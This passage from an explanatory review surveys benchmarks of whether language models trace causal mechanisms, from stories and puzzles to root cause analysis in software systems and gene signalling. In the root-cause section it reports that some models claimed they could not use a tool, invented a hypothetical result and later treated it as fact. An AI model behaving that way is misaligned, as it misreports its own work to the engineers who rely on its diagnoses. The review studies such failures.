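The stories made from web sentences are a less fair test because some are incoherent. In one, fatigue causes accidents in mines and factories, and in the next sentence "these accidents" are the leading cause of injury for people aged 1 to 34. The second sentence obviously comes from a text about something else. A careful reader might doubt that such a story describes a single causal chain, so "no" is sometimes a defensible answer. The stories GPT-4o wrote itself don't have this problem, and it still got about a third of the surprising relations in them wrong.

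On the invented stories, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse than the Llama models with surprising relations. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the larger models were trained on more text and so were more strongly biased toward expected relations. The pattern, which would fit the parrot view well, did not hold for the CauseNet stories, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.4% and 48.8% on surprising relations, slightly below GPT-4o.

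### Drawing the graph first

GPT-4o could usually write out a story's causal graph correctly even when its direct answers were wrong. Answers read from the graph were as accurate for stories told backward as for those told forward, and nearly as accurate for surprising relations as for expected ones. GPT-4o's wrong direct answers therefore did not mean it had misunderstood the text, which supports the third view, that a final answer alone is a poor guide to whether a model has the steps right.

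Part of the improvement probably came from the prompt. For the CauseNet stories, it included a list of the events and an instruction to arrange all of them in a single chain. This implied that every event was connected to every other, so the model only had to find the order. To answer a yes-or-no question, a model has to determine whether two events are connected at all.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the improvement disappeared for backward stories when GPT-4o received its own graph along with the story. The prompt explained that each event in the list caused all the later ones, so GPT-4o only had to look up two events and see which came first. When using this remedy, it is therefore better to read the answer from the graph, either directly or with a program, than to ask the model again.

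Extracting the graph first helped less when the mechanism branched. In one such story, heavy rain causes both a power cut and flooded streets, which together cause a traffic jam. The models did only slightly worse on branching stories than on simple chains, but the remedy did not help much with the branching stories from CauseNet. Most real mechanisms branch, so models will probably do worse in ordinary use than the near-perfect scores in the table suggest.

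### Three questions about the same passage

The stories test whether a model can read a mechanism. METER also tests whether it can work out what would happen if part of the mechanism changed. Li and colleagues built METER's questions from cause-effect pairs that three leading models, without seeing the passage, all judged to have no inherent causal link. A model therefore has to find the connection in the passage instead of relying on general knowledge.

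Accuracy was 15.78 percentage points lower on questions about interventions than on questions about plain causes, and 26.27 points lower on counterfactual questions. These drops are averages over 12 models and several styles of prompt, and very small models make them larger. Qwen3-0.6B got 26% of the counterfactual questions right, when guessing would give 20%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy dropped by 11.6 points on interventions and 20.5 points on counterfactuals.

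People scored 95.8% on plain causes, 92.8% on interventions and 91.0% on counterfactuals. A language model drafted the answer key, which may contain mistakes, but these probably don't explain most of GPT-5's errors on the counterfactuals. GPT-5 got 28% of those questions wrong, whereas only about 9% of the answers would be faulty even if every human mistake were due to the key.

The questions about plain causes may instead be easy because their correct answers come directly from the causes and effects marked in the passage, so a model can get far by matching words. Qwen3-4B scored 87.0% on these questions, almost the same as a model eight times its size. On counterfactual questions, the larger model scored 61% and Qwen3-4B scored 43%.

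Li and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type. An irrelevant fact is true but has no causal link to the question. If a car crashed because its brakes failed, "the car was driving on Main Street" is an irrelevant fact. An unfounded statement makes a claim the passage doesn't support. For the patient with the blocked artery, "the procedure will cut deaths by 50%" is unfounded because the passage gives no such figure. The table shows roughly how many answers of each type Gemini 3 Flash chose, calculated from the published percentages.

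| Type of wrong answer | Plain cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | 193 | 204 | 230 |
| Unfounded statement | 122 | 438 | 705 |
| Contradicts the passage or question | 51 | 172 | 367 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 57 | 139 | 93 |

Li and colleagues conclude that irrelevant facts are the main problem for plain causes, and that departing from the text is the main problem for the other two. This correctly describes each problem's share of the errors, but the number of errors from irrelevant facts did not fall as the questions got harder. Gemini 3 Flash made about as many of these errors on the harder questions, and it also chose many more answers that contradicted the passage or had no support in it.

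One possible reason for the drops is that models overlook the relevant sentences. When the researchers marked those sentences in the prompt, accuracy rose by 3 points for plain causes, 2.5 for interventions and 4.6 for counterfactuals. These gains are small compared with the drops, so models seem to have much more trouble working out how a change to one event would affect the others than finding the right sentences.

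This pattern partly fits the parrot view, since models did best when the answer was already in the text. But the best models still got more than 70% of the counterfactuals right, even though leading models didn't recognise the underlying links without the passage. Recalled associations are therefore unlikely to explain that score. The results suggest that models can follow a stated mechanism, but less reliably than people can.

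### Why the effects of two links multiply

Stories and passages mostly test whether an effect occurs. Many practical questions are about how large the effect is, and a stated mechanism can be used to answer those too. Suppose drought (X) affects flooding (Y) only by hardening the soil (M). Each of the three either happens or doesn't, and no outside factor influences more than one of them (no confounding).

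Let a₁ be the probability of hard soil if there is a drought, and a₀ the probability if there isn't. Let b₁ be the probability of a flood if the soil is hard, and b₀ the probability if it is soft. The effect of the first link is a₁ − a₀, and the effect of the second is b₁ − b₀.

A flood can follow hard soil or soft soil, so its probability with a drought is

a₁b₁ + (1 − a₁)b₀ = b₀ + a₁(b₁ − b₀)

Without a drought, it is

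b₀ + a₀(b₁ − b₀)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the total effect of drought on flooding:

Total effect = (a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀)

For example, suppose drought raises the probability of hard soil from 0.2 to 0.8, and hard soil raises the probability of a flood from 0.2 to 0.7. The effects of the two links are 0.6 and 0.5, so the total effect is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Adding up the cases with and without hard soil gives the same result. The probability of a flood is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60 with a drought and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30 without one, a difference of 0.30.

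The rule gives the wrong total if drought also causes floods by killing plants, because the product leaves out that route. The total would also be wrong if clay ground made both hard soil and floods more likely, because comparing places with hard and soft soil would then exaggerate the second link. That link might appear to be 0.7 instead of 0.5, which would make the total 0.42.

The rule also explains why long chains, such as the one from cold weather to death from a stroke, tend to have weak effects. Four links of 0.5 each multiply to about 0.06.

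### Whether the parts agree with the whole

Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues turned this rule into a test in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (ICML 2025). They define compositional causal reasoning as the ability to work out how the effects of a mechanism's parts combine into the effect of the whole, and how the effect of the whole breaks down into the effects of the parts.

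The test is a puzzle about a party. Xinyu is happy with at least seven candies. Ara is happy if Xinyu is happy or if Ara gets at least seven candies. Similar rules cover six other guests, ending with Yasmin. The prompt contains the rules, the number of candies each guest receives, and a question about whether a particular guest is happy. A second prompt repeats the question but adds the assumption that Xinyu is happy regardless of the number of candies.

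The researchers asked such questions for many random distributions of candies. They calculated one guest's effect on another from how often the answer changed when the assumption changed. Every route from Xinyu to Yasmin runs through Celine and then Daphne, so the total effect should equal the product of the effects of Xinyu on Celine, Celine on Daphne, and Daphne on Yasmin.

A model's results can be invalid, meaning they differ from the truth, or inconsistent, meaning they conflict with one another. The table applies this distinction to the drought example, where the correct values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.30.

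| Type of reasoning | First link | Second link | Product | Model's total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and consistent | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Valid but inconsistent | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Invalid but consistent | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Invalid and inconsistent | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Of the seven models that Maasch and colleagues tested, only o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was valid and consistent. A model counted as valid if at least 90% of its estimates were within 10% of the correct value. When the prompt included two worked examples, GPT-4o was inconsistent but close to valid. It was mostly right about the effects between guests close together in the chain, but none of its estimates of Xinyu's total effect on Yasmin was accurate enough. Without the examples, at most 3% of its estimates of any given effect were accurate enough. The other models, from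 the Llama and Phi families, were invalid and inconsistent.

For most models, average errors grew steadily with the number of mediators between two guests. The exceptions were o1 and GPT-4o with worked examples, though GPT-4o still made much larger errors with six mediators than with three. Errors probably grew because each extra mediator adds another rule to apply, and a mistake in applying one rule carries through to the end.

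In its written answers, GPT-4o sometimes left out a guest whose happiness mattered, drew a conclusion that didn't follow, or stopped partway along the chain without explanation. Some of the Llama models' errors came from poor handling of numbers.

This is one toy puzzle, which the researchers designed to demonstrate their method, and all the models are old. Still, knowledge of the world doesn't help with invented rules about candies, so o1's success is evidence against the parrot view as a general claim. GPT-4o's results are a good reason to score the steps and the answer separately, since it would have scored highly on a test of short stretches of the chain and zero on a test of the total effect.

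Comparing answers to related questions also helps show when a model succeeds only because of how one question is worded. Clarke and colleagues deleted single words and word fragments from CLadder questions, which also state their mechanism, and ran each version 100 times. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but almost always got it wrong after "hard" was removed from "hard-working". It was right only 8% of the time on a nearly identical question about other variables. The calculation does not depend on the deleted word, which suggests that the model relied on surface patterns.

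### Which inputs were necessary

An engineer who finds a fault usually wants to know which earlier events it depended on and what happened next. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can work out both for small simulated machines whose rules are all in the prompt. At each step, a machine reads some true-or-false inputs, moves to a new state and produces an output.

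One example is a bot that handles proposed changes to a program. It checks whether the tests pass and whether a reviewer approves. On the first day both are true and the change proceeds; if either had been false, the bot would have put it on hold. On the second day both are false and the change goes on hold. But the bot is now in a state that allows only one move, so it would have put the change on hold whatever the inputs were. The failed tests did not cause the delay, although they appear to.

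The model's first task is to run the machine forward, giving the state and output at each step. Its second is to find the smallest set of inputs that had to be as they were for a certain output to occur. The prompt includes a method for deciding this, which is to change an input and check whether the output changes.

DeepSeek R1 got 96.0% of steps right when running machines forward and 32.1% when identifying the necessary inputs. A later version of the study includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer Claude models have since overtaken. It scored 82.6% at running machines forward and, counting only the steps where at least one input mattered, 32.8% at identifying the necessary inputs. More than 94% of the errors in identifying necessary inputs involved listing inputs that weren't needed, such as the failed tests on the second day.

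Holzer and colleagues conclude that models simulate a system without understanding what caused its behaviour. But models may score lower on the second task partly because it takes much more work. A model has to change each input in turn and run the machine again each time. If it gets each step right 96% of the time, it will complete a ten-step run without error only about two thirds of the time. Some of the low scores may also come from formatting, since answers that the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong.

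The type of error is more informative than the size of the gap. If the models had made random slips in simulation, they should have omitted necessary inputs as well as added unnecessary ones, but they mostly added unnecessary ones. When they couldn't finish checking, they may have listed whatever was true at the time. METER's irrelevant facts are a similar mistake, in which a model treats something true about the situation as a cause.

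These results don't fit the parrot view neatly. DeepSeek R1 was very good at running an unfamiliar machine forward, which requires following its rules. But it was not good at working out which parts of the past mattered, which is what a user who asks "why did this happen?" wants to know. Models that can write code may be able to avoid this problem, because a program can try every alternative. Holzer and colleagues used such a program to produce the correct answers.

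### Mediators in data

Real problems rarely come with every rule written out. In CausalPitfalls, the benchmark that Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, introduced, models receive a dataset of more than 500 cases and a question whose wording gives varying amounts of help. Three of its 15 kinds of problem are about mediation, and each makes it harder to find the total effect by multiplying two links:

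- A study-skills programme affects how much pupils exercise, and exercise affects their test scores. Family income influences both exercise and scores, so a simple comparison of active and inactive pupils gives the wrong effect for exercise.
- A training course improves students' coping skills, which builds their social support, which improves their mental health. A model has to put the two mediators in the right order and follow the effect through both.
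- An economic stimulus does more for employment when consumers are confident. The effect of the stimulus then depends on the level of the mediator, so no single number describes it.

The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the ten models. In the code version, the model writes a program to analyse the data before it answers.

| Model | Mediation | Mediation, with code | All problems | All problems, with code |
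|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 57.7 | 50.0 | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 53.8 | 47.1 | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.3 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 41.7 | 26.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 12.9 |

All ten models did better on mediation than on the benchmark as a whole, with and without code, contrary to a caption in the paper that describes mediation as one of the two areas where all models struggled most. Writing code raised the overall scores of most of the stronger models but usually lowered their mediation scores, probably because their mediation programs were among the most likely to crash or give unusable results.

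The grading gives points for identifying the outside factor, choosing a suitable method, estimating the effects and reporting the uncertainty. A model can earn many of these points by describing a correct analysis without carrying it out, so a score of 50 does not mean that half the estimates were right. Because the published totals combine the points for method with the points for the numbers, readers can't tell from them whether models measured the mediated effect correctly.

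Across all kinds of problem, o4-mini scored 60.7 without code when the question gave the most guidance and 17.8 when it gave none. The easiest questions on one statistical trap, for instance, name the outside factor and ask the model to adjust for it. The gap suggests that models have usable knowledge but don't always apply it unprompted. Part of the gap may come from the grading, because the easy questions also ask for things that earn points, such as confidence intervals, and the hardest ones don't.

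Du and colleagues separately gave three models data showing that a drink either improved or harmed health, and presented each version under two names. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink beneficial when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar", whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged it beneficial in all four cases, so it was right only in the two where the data showed a benefit. As GPT-4o did with the stressful job, the two models that followed the name answered from what such things usually do rather than from the evidence in the prompt. This favours the parrot view for these older models, at least when they have to read raw data without running any analysis.

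## Whether a correct diagnosis rests on a correct path in software and data systems

When a website fails, engineers must use a mass of records to work out what broke and how the trouble spread. No story states the mechanism for them, and no training text describes the incident. Root cause analysis, the search for the original fault behind a failure, therefore tests whether a model can find a mechanism as well as follow one. It also avoids a weakness of the climate tests, because the testers can know the true cause for certain.

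### Breaking a system on purpose

A large web application usually consists of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. They produce telemetry, a running record made up of logs (written messages), metrics (measurements such as memory use) and traces (the route each request took from service to service).

To build a test, researchers break one service and save the telemetry from before and after. Because they caused the failure, they know the root cause and can follow its effects forward to the alarm. The model gets only the telemetry and has to work backward to the cause. *OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1* (2026) is a public set of 635 such failures. In one case, researchers overloaded the processor of the search service in a hotel-booking application, and alarms went off in that service and in the front end, the part that customers use.

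Faults often travel in the opposite direction to requests. As Edge Delta's *Blast Radius Bench* (2026) explains, a slow service delays the service that called it, so the one that raises the alarm is usually the last affected. In the hotel application, the front end calls search, so a fault in search slows the front end. A model that assumes causes follow the order of the calls will blame the front end instead of search.

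A test can be easy even when its designers know the true cause of each failure. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) examined older public benchmarks and found that in most cases the broken service also had the most prominent symptoms. A model could get these cases right by picking the service with the most prominent symptoms, without tracing how the fault spread. Injected faults are also simpler than real ones. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* points out that in practice several faults can occur at once, and that their alarms then overlap.

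### The right service without the path

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the path from fault to symptom in 500 failures and tested 11 leading models on them. On average, the models named exactly the right set of faulty services in 20.7% of cases. They named at least one correct service in 76.0%, and connected that service to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5%. So in about a fifth of the cases where a model named a correct service (14.5 of 76.0 percentage points), it did not connect that service to the symptom by a verified path.

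The two figures for correct services are so far apart because one standard is strict and the other lenient. Naming one extra service is enough to fail the strict test. According to an account hosted on Hugging Face, models lost points on a similar benchmark, ITBench-AA, for listing symptoms alongside the true cause and for naming the tool that injected the fault, which is arguably the real root cause. On the lenient test, a model that lists many services has more chances to include a correct one, so some of the 76% may reflect luck. Requiring a path is one way to find out how much.

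### Five thousand diagnoses

Lu and colleagues compared whole paths, using 500 failures from RCABench, the benchmark that came out of the 2025 critique. The failures occurred in Train Ticket, a railway booking system built for research. The models worked as agents that could run queries and use the results to decide what to look at next. The researchers tested nine frameworks, the programs that organise this work, with Qwen 3.5 Plus. They also tested one of the frameworks, ThinkDepth.ai, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of ten configurations and 5,000 runs.

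At the end of each run, the agent named the faulty service and gave a graph of how the fault had spread. The table shows six of the configurations. Claude Code ran on Qwen here rather than on a Claude model.

| Framework and model | Correct service (%) | Node F1, correct runs | Edge F1, correct runs | Edge F1, wrong runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen | 42.6 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| OpsAgent, Qwen | 45.8 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
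| TaskWeaver, Qwen | 65.2 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Claude Code, Qwen | 79.6 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen | 79.2 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet | 90.0 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

The framework mABC is the clearest example of a correct answer without a mechanism. It found the right service in 43% of cases, but hardly any of its links in those cases matched the reference. The better frameworks scored much higher on links, though none averaged above 0.67 in its correct runs. An agent would get that score if it gave three links, two of them right, and the reference also had three.

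In the wrong runs, the agents usually got more wrong than the starting point. If the reference path is A→B→C→D and an agent stops one step short, naming B as the root cause and giving B→C→D, its edge F1 is still 2×2/(2+3) = 0.8. The wrong runs averaged 0.37 at best.

Replacing Qwen with Sonnet raised ThinkDepth.ai's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points but left its scores for correct runs almost unchanged. Lu and colleagues conclude that even correct diagnoses rest on partial causal maps, and that finding the links is harder than finding the affected services. Their conclusion is convincing for mABC but less certain for the best configurations. If a reference graph merges two separate routes of three links each, an agent that traces one route perfectly gets an edge F1 of 2×3/(3+6) = 0.67 and a node F1 of 2×4/(4+6) = 0.80, very close to ThinkDepth.ai's averages. It is unclear from the averages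 how often this happened, but if the reference graphs limited the scores in this way, that would explain why a stronger model didn't raise them.

Sonnet's average also covers harder cases. Sonnet diagnosed 450 failures correctly and Qwen diagnosed 396, and most of the difference came from failures with long paths. Getting the same average on harder cases could mean Sonnet is slightly better at tracing links.

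### Longer paths

The next table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses by the number of links on the shortest route from the fault to the alarm.

| Framework and model | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIQ, Qwen | 86.8 | 82.0 | 59.6 | 42.9 |
| Claude Code, Qwen | 89.5 | 79.8 | 68.1 | 57.1 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen | 85.5 | 82.0 | 66.0 | 57.1 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet | 88.2 | 88.6 | 96.8 | 85.7 |

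With Qwen, these frameworks did much worse as the path got longer. With Sonnet they did not, and they scored higher on four links than on two. Judging by the percentages, only about 21 failures had five links, so the last column compares 18 correct diagnoses for Sonnet with 12 for Qwen in the same framework. About 94 failures had four links, and the gap there is too large to be chance. A better model can evidently overcome the difficulty of a longer path.

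The two models also investigated differently. Lu and colleagues checked whether each query followed up relevant evidence from the previous one. Sonnet followed up at least some of it in 54.3% of rounds, and Qwen in 24.9%. Sonnet tested the memory, processor or other resources of particular services in 82.8% of its runs, compared with 16.6% for Qwen, which kept returning to logs and traces. Searching longer didn't compensate, as both models ran more queries within ThinkDepth.ai when they got the answer wrong than when they got it right. Sonnet cost $4.64 per failure, compared with $0.21 for Qwen.

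These results count against the strong form of the parrot view. A model may have read about Train Ticket, which is open source, but it can't have read which service the testers broke in a given run or how the fault spread. A model may still reach some correct answers without tracing the path, by using a rule of thumb such as blaming the service with the most errors.

### Untested links and reversed calls

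To find out why diagnoses failed, two of the researchers read all 154 ThinkDepth.ai runs that named the wrong service, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen. They sorted the errors into three families by whether the agent never gathered the decisive evidence, misread it, or ignored it when reasoning. The table gives the percentage of failed runs with each error, and most runs had several.

| Family | Error | Sonnet | Qwen |
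|---|---|---|---|
| Not gathered | Did not test a claimed link between two services | 54.0 | 68.3 |
| Not gathered | Did not check the resources of named services | 34.0 | 63.5 |
| Not gathered | Made no comparison with the healthy system | 26.0 | 51.9 |
| Not gathered | Did not narrow the fault to a specific part | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Not gathered | Did not check that the cause came first | 4.0 | 8.7 |
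| Not gathered | Did not check whether other services had the same signal | 2.0 | 25.0 |
| Misread | Confused the calling service with the one it called | 86.0 | 61.5 |
| Misread | Took the loudest signal for the cause | 42.0 | 32.7 |
| Misread | Took silence or missing data for health | 30.0 | 44.2 |
| Reasoning | Described the fault with a state outside the allowed list | 82.0 | 20.2 |
| Reasoning | Kept an early hypothesis despite later evidence | 28.0 | 34.6 |
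| Reasoning | Dropped a source of evidence after an error or empty result | 0.0 | 12.5 |

An agent leaves a link untested when it writes that one service's trouble caused another's without looking at the requests between them. In the hotel example, an agent can confuse the calling service with the one it called. It sees that the front end's request to search took ten seconds and blames the front end, although the delay was in search. GPT-4o made a similar error with stories told backward, mistaking the order of the text for the order of causes.

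Reversals appeared in 86% of Sonnet's failed runs and 61.5% of Qwen's, but Sonnet failed less often. Out of 500 runs each, Sonnet had 43 failed runs with a reversal and Qwen had 64. The gap was wider for failed runs with an untested link, with 27 for Sonnet and 71 for Qwen. Sonnet, the stronger model, was therefore much better at gathering evidence but only somewhat better at identifying which way a fault had travelled. Sonnet used states outside the allowed list in more runs than Qwen (41 against 21), though some of this may be a failure to follow the required format.

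These figures come only from wrong diagnoses, but correct ones can contain the same errors. Lu and colleagues looked for 11 of the 12 errors in a second benchmark, RCA100, where six frameworks each diagnosed 57 failures with two models. Wrong runs had 3.29 kinds of error on average and correct runs had 0.71. The average across all runs was 1.94, which implies that about 52% of them were correct. Untested links appeared in 57.3% of all runs, so even if every wrong run had one, at least 18% of the correct runs did too. The confusion between caller and called appeared in only 11.8% of all runs, so its high share among ThinkDepth.ai's failures may not be typical.

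Other studies suggest that some errors persist across models. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran five models on the 335 failures in the original OpenRCA and sorted the errors into 12 types. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), the most common types occurred in both strong and weak models, and better prompts alone did not remove them.

The newest models still have trouble with cascading failures. In October 2026 Edge Delta, which sells monitoring software, published a test of how well 34 models reconstruct the spread of a failure. GPT-6 Astra came first with a score of 0.726, and the best pass rate was 65%. GPT-5.4-mini, a small, older model, scored 0.626, slightly below Claude Fable 5 at 0.637. The ranking is rough because the test had only 17 scenarios, but the small gap between old and new models is surprising given the large gap between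 Qwen and Sonnet.

### Paths that exist but are not the true one

For *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, a team at the University of Waterloo ran 48,000 diagnoses of simulated failures with six open-weight models. The runs covered 300 faults in two applications, with many variations in the method and the form of the input. The researchers made the task easier than in the other studies by giving the models a list of alerts, so they did not have to search raw telemetry, and access to a map of how the system's components were connected. Each model then gave three ranked hypotheses, each with a faulty component, a type of fault and a path.

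The study's path score only measures whether each step exists on the map. If a database is connected to a web service, a path from one to the other passes even if the database was healthy. The table shows the percentage of faults for which at least one of the three hypotheses had a valid path, and the percentage for which at least one had the right component and type of fault. In these runs, the models alternated between reasoning and looking things up.

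| Model | Smaller system: valid path | Smaller system: right fault | Larger system: valid path | Larger system: right fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73 | 31 | 73 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 22 | 35 | 30 | 8.8 |
| Command R+ | 23 | 26 | 32 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2 | 29 | 8 | 8.3 |
| Random guessing | – | 6 | – | 0.4 |

On the larger system, Llama 3.3 usually gave a path that the fault could have taken, but it almost never identified the fault. A path that fits the system's design is therefore weak evidence that a diagnosis is right. On the smaller system, Qwen 3 4B identified 29% of the faults but gave a valid path for only 2%. For at least 27% of the faults, it therefore identified the fault even though none of its three paths existed.

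One reason is that Qwen 3 4B explored the map in only 23.4% of these runs and otherwise had to make the paths up. It could often find the fault anyway, perhaps because an alert about memory in one service suggests a memory fault there. Looking things up mainly helped with paths. When Llama 3.3 was given the whole map and had to answer immediately, 61% of its paths on the smaller system were valid, compared with 73% when it could look things up, but it identified the fault correctly at nearly the same rate (29% and 31%).

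Removing the alerts based on traces often improved the results, raising the share of valid paths by up to 28 percentage points, even though traces are the most direct record of which service called which. The researchers noticed that models focused on the calls in the traces and overlooked other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. The trace alerts were also so numerous that they obscured rarer and more useful signals.

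### Sixteen ways to reason badly

The Waterloo team also drew up a list of 16 reasoning failures and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 runs. Two of the researchers reviewed its labels on 30 runs and reported a kappa of 0.92. Runs had about five of the 16 failures on average. Several of these concern the causal steps themselves:

- Blaming the messenger. A web service logs that an error occurred in a service it depends on, and the model names the web service as the root cause.
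- Putting the effect before the cause. A database starts saving a backup at 12:20, and the model blames this for memory problems that began at 12:15.
- Relying on a connection that doesn't exist. The model says that heavy disk use on one machine slowed the shipping service, which runs on a different machine.

Other failures concern how the model investigates. Some models wrote that they couldn't use a tool, generated a hypothetical result, and later treated it as fact. Four failures were most clearly associated with wrong answers: settling on one hypothesis too early, repeating the same plan without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a claim that later evidence contradicted. When any of these was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. The failures may not have caused the wrong answers, since a hard case can produce both.

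Blaming the messenger and relying on weak evidence were slightly more common in runs with a correct answer. The researchers attribute this to requiring three hypotheses per run. A run counted as correct if any hypothesis was right and as flawed if any was flawed, so a model that was sure of its first answer could have its run counted as flawed because of the hypotheses it added to reach three. For the same reason, the analysis can't show how often the correct hypothesis itself relied on a bad step.

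### A wrong exchange rate

Agents can write a convincing path after settling on an answer, so it also helps to know what they looked at. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027), a benchmark released ahead of a 2027 conference, recorded every item that an agent opened while looking for faults in data pipelines, which are series of steps that turn raw records into tables and reports. Pipeline software already records which table feeds which, so the researchers could inject a fault and automatically derive its path to the symptom.

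In their main example, a company's dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when it should show $127 million. No test fails and no error message appears. The fault spreads like this:

1. A mistake in a date shifts the table of exchange rates by one day, so it supplies the previous day's rates.
2. The payments table uses these rates to convert payments into dollars.
3. The revenue table adds up the converted payments.
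4. The dashboard displays the total.

There are also two false leads, a harmless copy of the payments data and a bug report that blames the dashboard.

Let V be the set of items the agent opened and P the set of items on the reference path, which here are the tables of exchange rates, payments and revenue. The score for evidence is

Evidence recall = |V ∩ P| / |P|

Kwok and colleagues call a correct answer unsupported if the agent's recall is below 0.5. They describe two agents that correctly blame the exchange-rate table. One inspects the rates and the payments and traces the connections between the tables, for a recall of 1. The other reads only the dashboard figure and a log, then guesses. The paper gives its recall as 1/3, although neither item is on the path as listed, so it would be 0. Both values are below 0.5, so the answer is unsupported.

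### How often correct answers lacked support

Kwok and colleagues gave 64 tasks to seven proprietary models, twice each. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is each model's average evidence recall over all its runs.

| Model | Correct | Correct and supported | Correct answers without support | Evidence recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8 | 58.6 | 14.8 | 82 |
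| Kimi K3 | 64.1 | 53.1 | 17.1 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3 | 52.3 | 17.3 | 69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.2 | 39.8 | 19.0 | 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4 | 34.4 | 17.0 | 84 |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5 | 23.4 | 23.1 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5 | 16.4 | 16.0 | 84 |

The models found the root cause in 48% of runs on average, and 18% of their correct answers lacked support. That share is close to the fifth reported in *OpenRCA 2.0*, but Fang and colleagues checked the path behind a diagnosis, while Kwok and colleagues checked what the agent had opened. More accurate models did not have a clearly lower share of unsupported answers. GPT-5.6 Sol was right more than three times as often as Gemini 3.5 Flash, but almost the same share of its correct answers lacked support.

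The exchange-rate example is unrepresentative because its fault is silent, and all 105 correct diagnoses of silent faults had enough support. All 75 unsupported diagnoses were among the 326 correct ones in which something had visibly failed, such as a test or a build. An error message can reveal the cause. For example, if someone renames a column and a later step fails because it can't find the old name, the message contains that name, and an agent can identify the fault without opening anything else. In a pilot study, GPT-5 found the cause in every case of this kind, but 92% of its diagnoses were unsupported.

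Kwok and colleagues tested this explanation by changing what the agents could see. Hiding the logs made little difference as long as the description of the problem stayed precise. When they also made the description vague, both accuracy and the share of lucky guesses fell. The agents had evidently been taking the answer from the wording of the problem, much as models did with CLadder's questions. "Lucky guess" is a harsh name for this, because an error message that names the missing column is real evidence, and an engineer would use it too. But the agent doesn't check how the fault reached the place where the error appeared.

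The score also accepts only one path. In 7 of the 64 tasks, an agent that followed a single shortest route from the symptom to the cause could fall below the threshold, so a sound diagnosis might count as unsupported.

High recall can also be misleading. Gemini 3.5 Flash opened 84% of the items on the reference paths, more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but still missed the cause four times out of five. It often opened the faulty table without recognising the fault. An agent that opened every table and then guessed would also get a perfect recall score. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that opening the evidence doesn't show that the answer depended on it. Showing that would require hiding the exchange-rate table's contents and checking whether the agent still blamed it, and they have tried such masking only in a small pilot.

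## Whether models recover mechanisms in biology and chemistry

A biologist who silences a gene knows what changed first and can measure the final effect, but usually has to infer the steps between, unlike an engineer who breaks a service on purpose and can trace the fault from start to finish. Tests in biology therefore tend to have reliable answers for the final effect but uncertain ones for the steps leading to it. In chemistry, textbooks give accepted mechanisms for hundreds of reactions, so tests can compare a model's steps with the accepted ones molecule by molecule.

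### How signals combine

A cell uses gene A to make a protein that may raise or lower the activity of gene B, and B may do the same to gene C. Biologists study these links by perturbing a cell, for instance with a drug or an edit that silences one gene, and measuring whether the activity of other genes rises, falls or stays the same.

Suppose an edit silences gene A, which normally activates B, and B inhibits C. With less A the cell has less B, and with less B to hold it back, C becomes more active. Multiplying signs gives the same result, with −1 for silencing A, +1 for the activating link and −1 for the inhibiting link:

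(−1) × (+1) × (−1) = +1

If A activates B and B activates C, an increase in A raises C. A model that labels the first link as inhibition, but gets the second right, wrongly predicts a fall in C. If it gets both links wrong, the errors cancel and it correctly predicts a rise.

Longer chains leave plenty of room for this kind of luck. If a model gets each of n signs wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the probability that it predicts the right direction is

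½ + ½(1 − 2e)ⁿ

If a model independently gets the sign of each link in a four-link chain wrong 20% of the time, it gets the overall sign right about 56% of the time. But it gets all four signs right only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so more than a quarter of its correct answers rely on wrong signs that cancel out.

The type of cell also matters. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the drug IN1451 makes the gene LZIC less active in myeloid cells and T cells but has no effect on it in natural killer cells, where LZIC has little activity to begin with. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, predicted that LZIC would become more active in all three cell types. For myeloid cells, it correctly said that the drug blocks the gene MAPK1, but it mistook the next gene in the chain, which supports LZIC, for one that represses it, and this error reversed its prediction.

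### Where the reference paths come from

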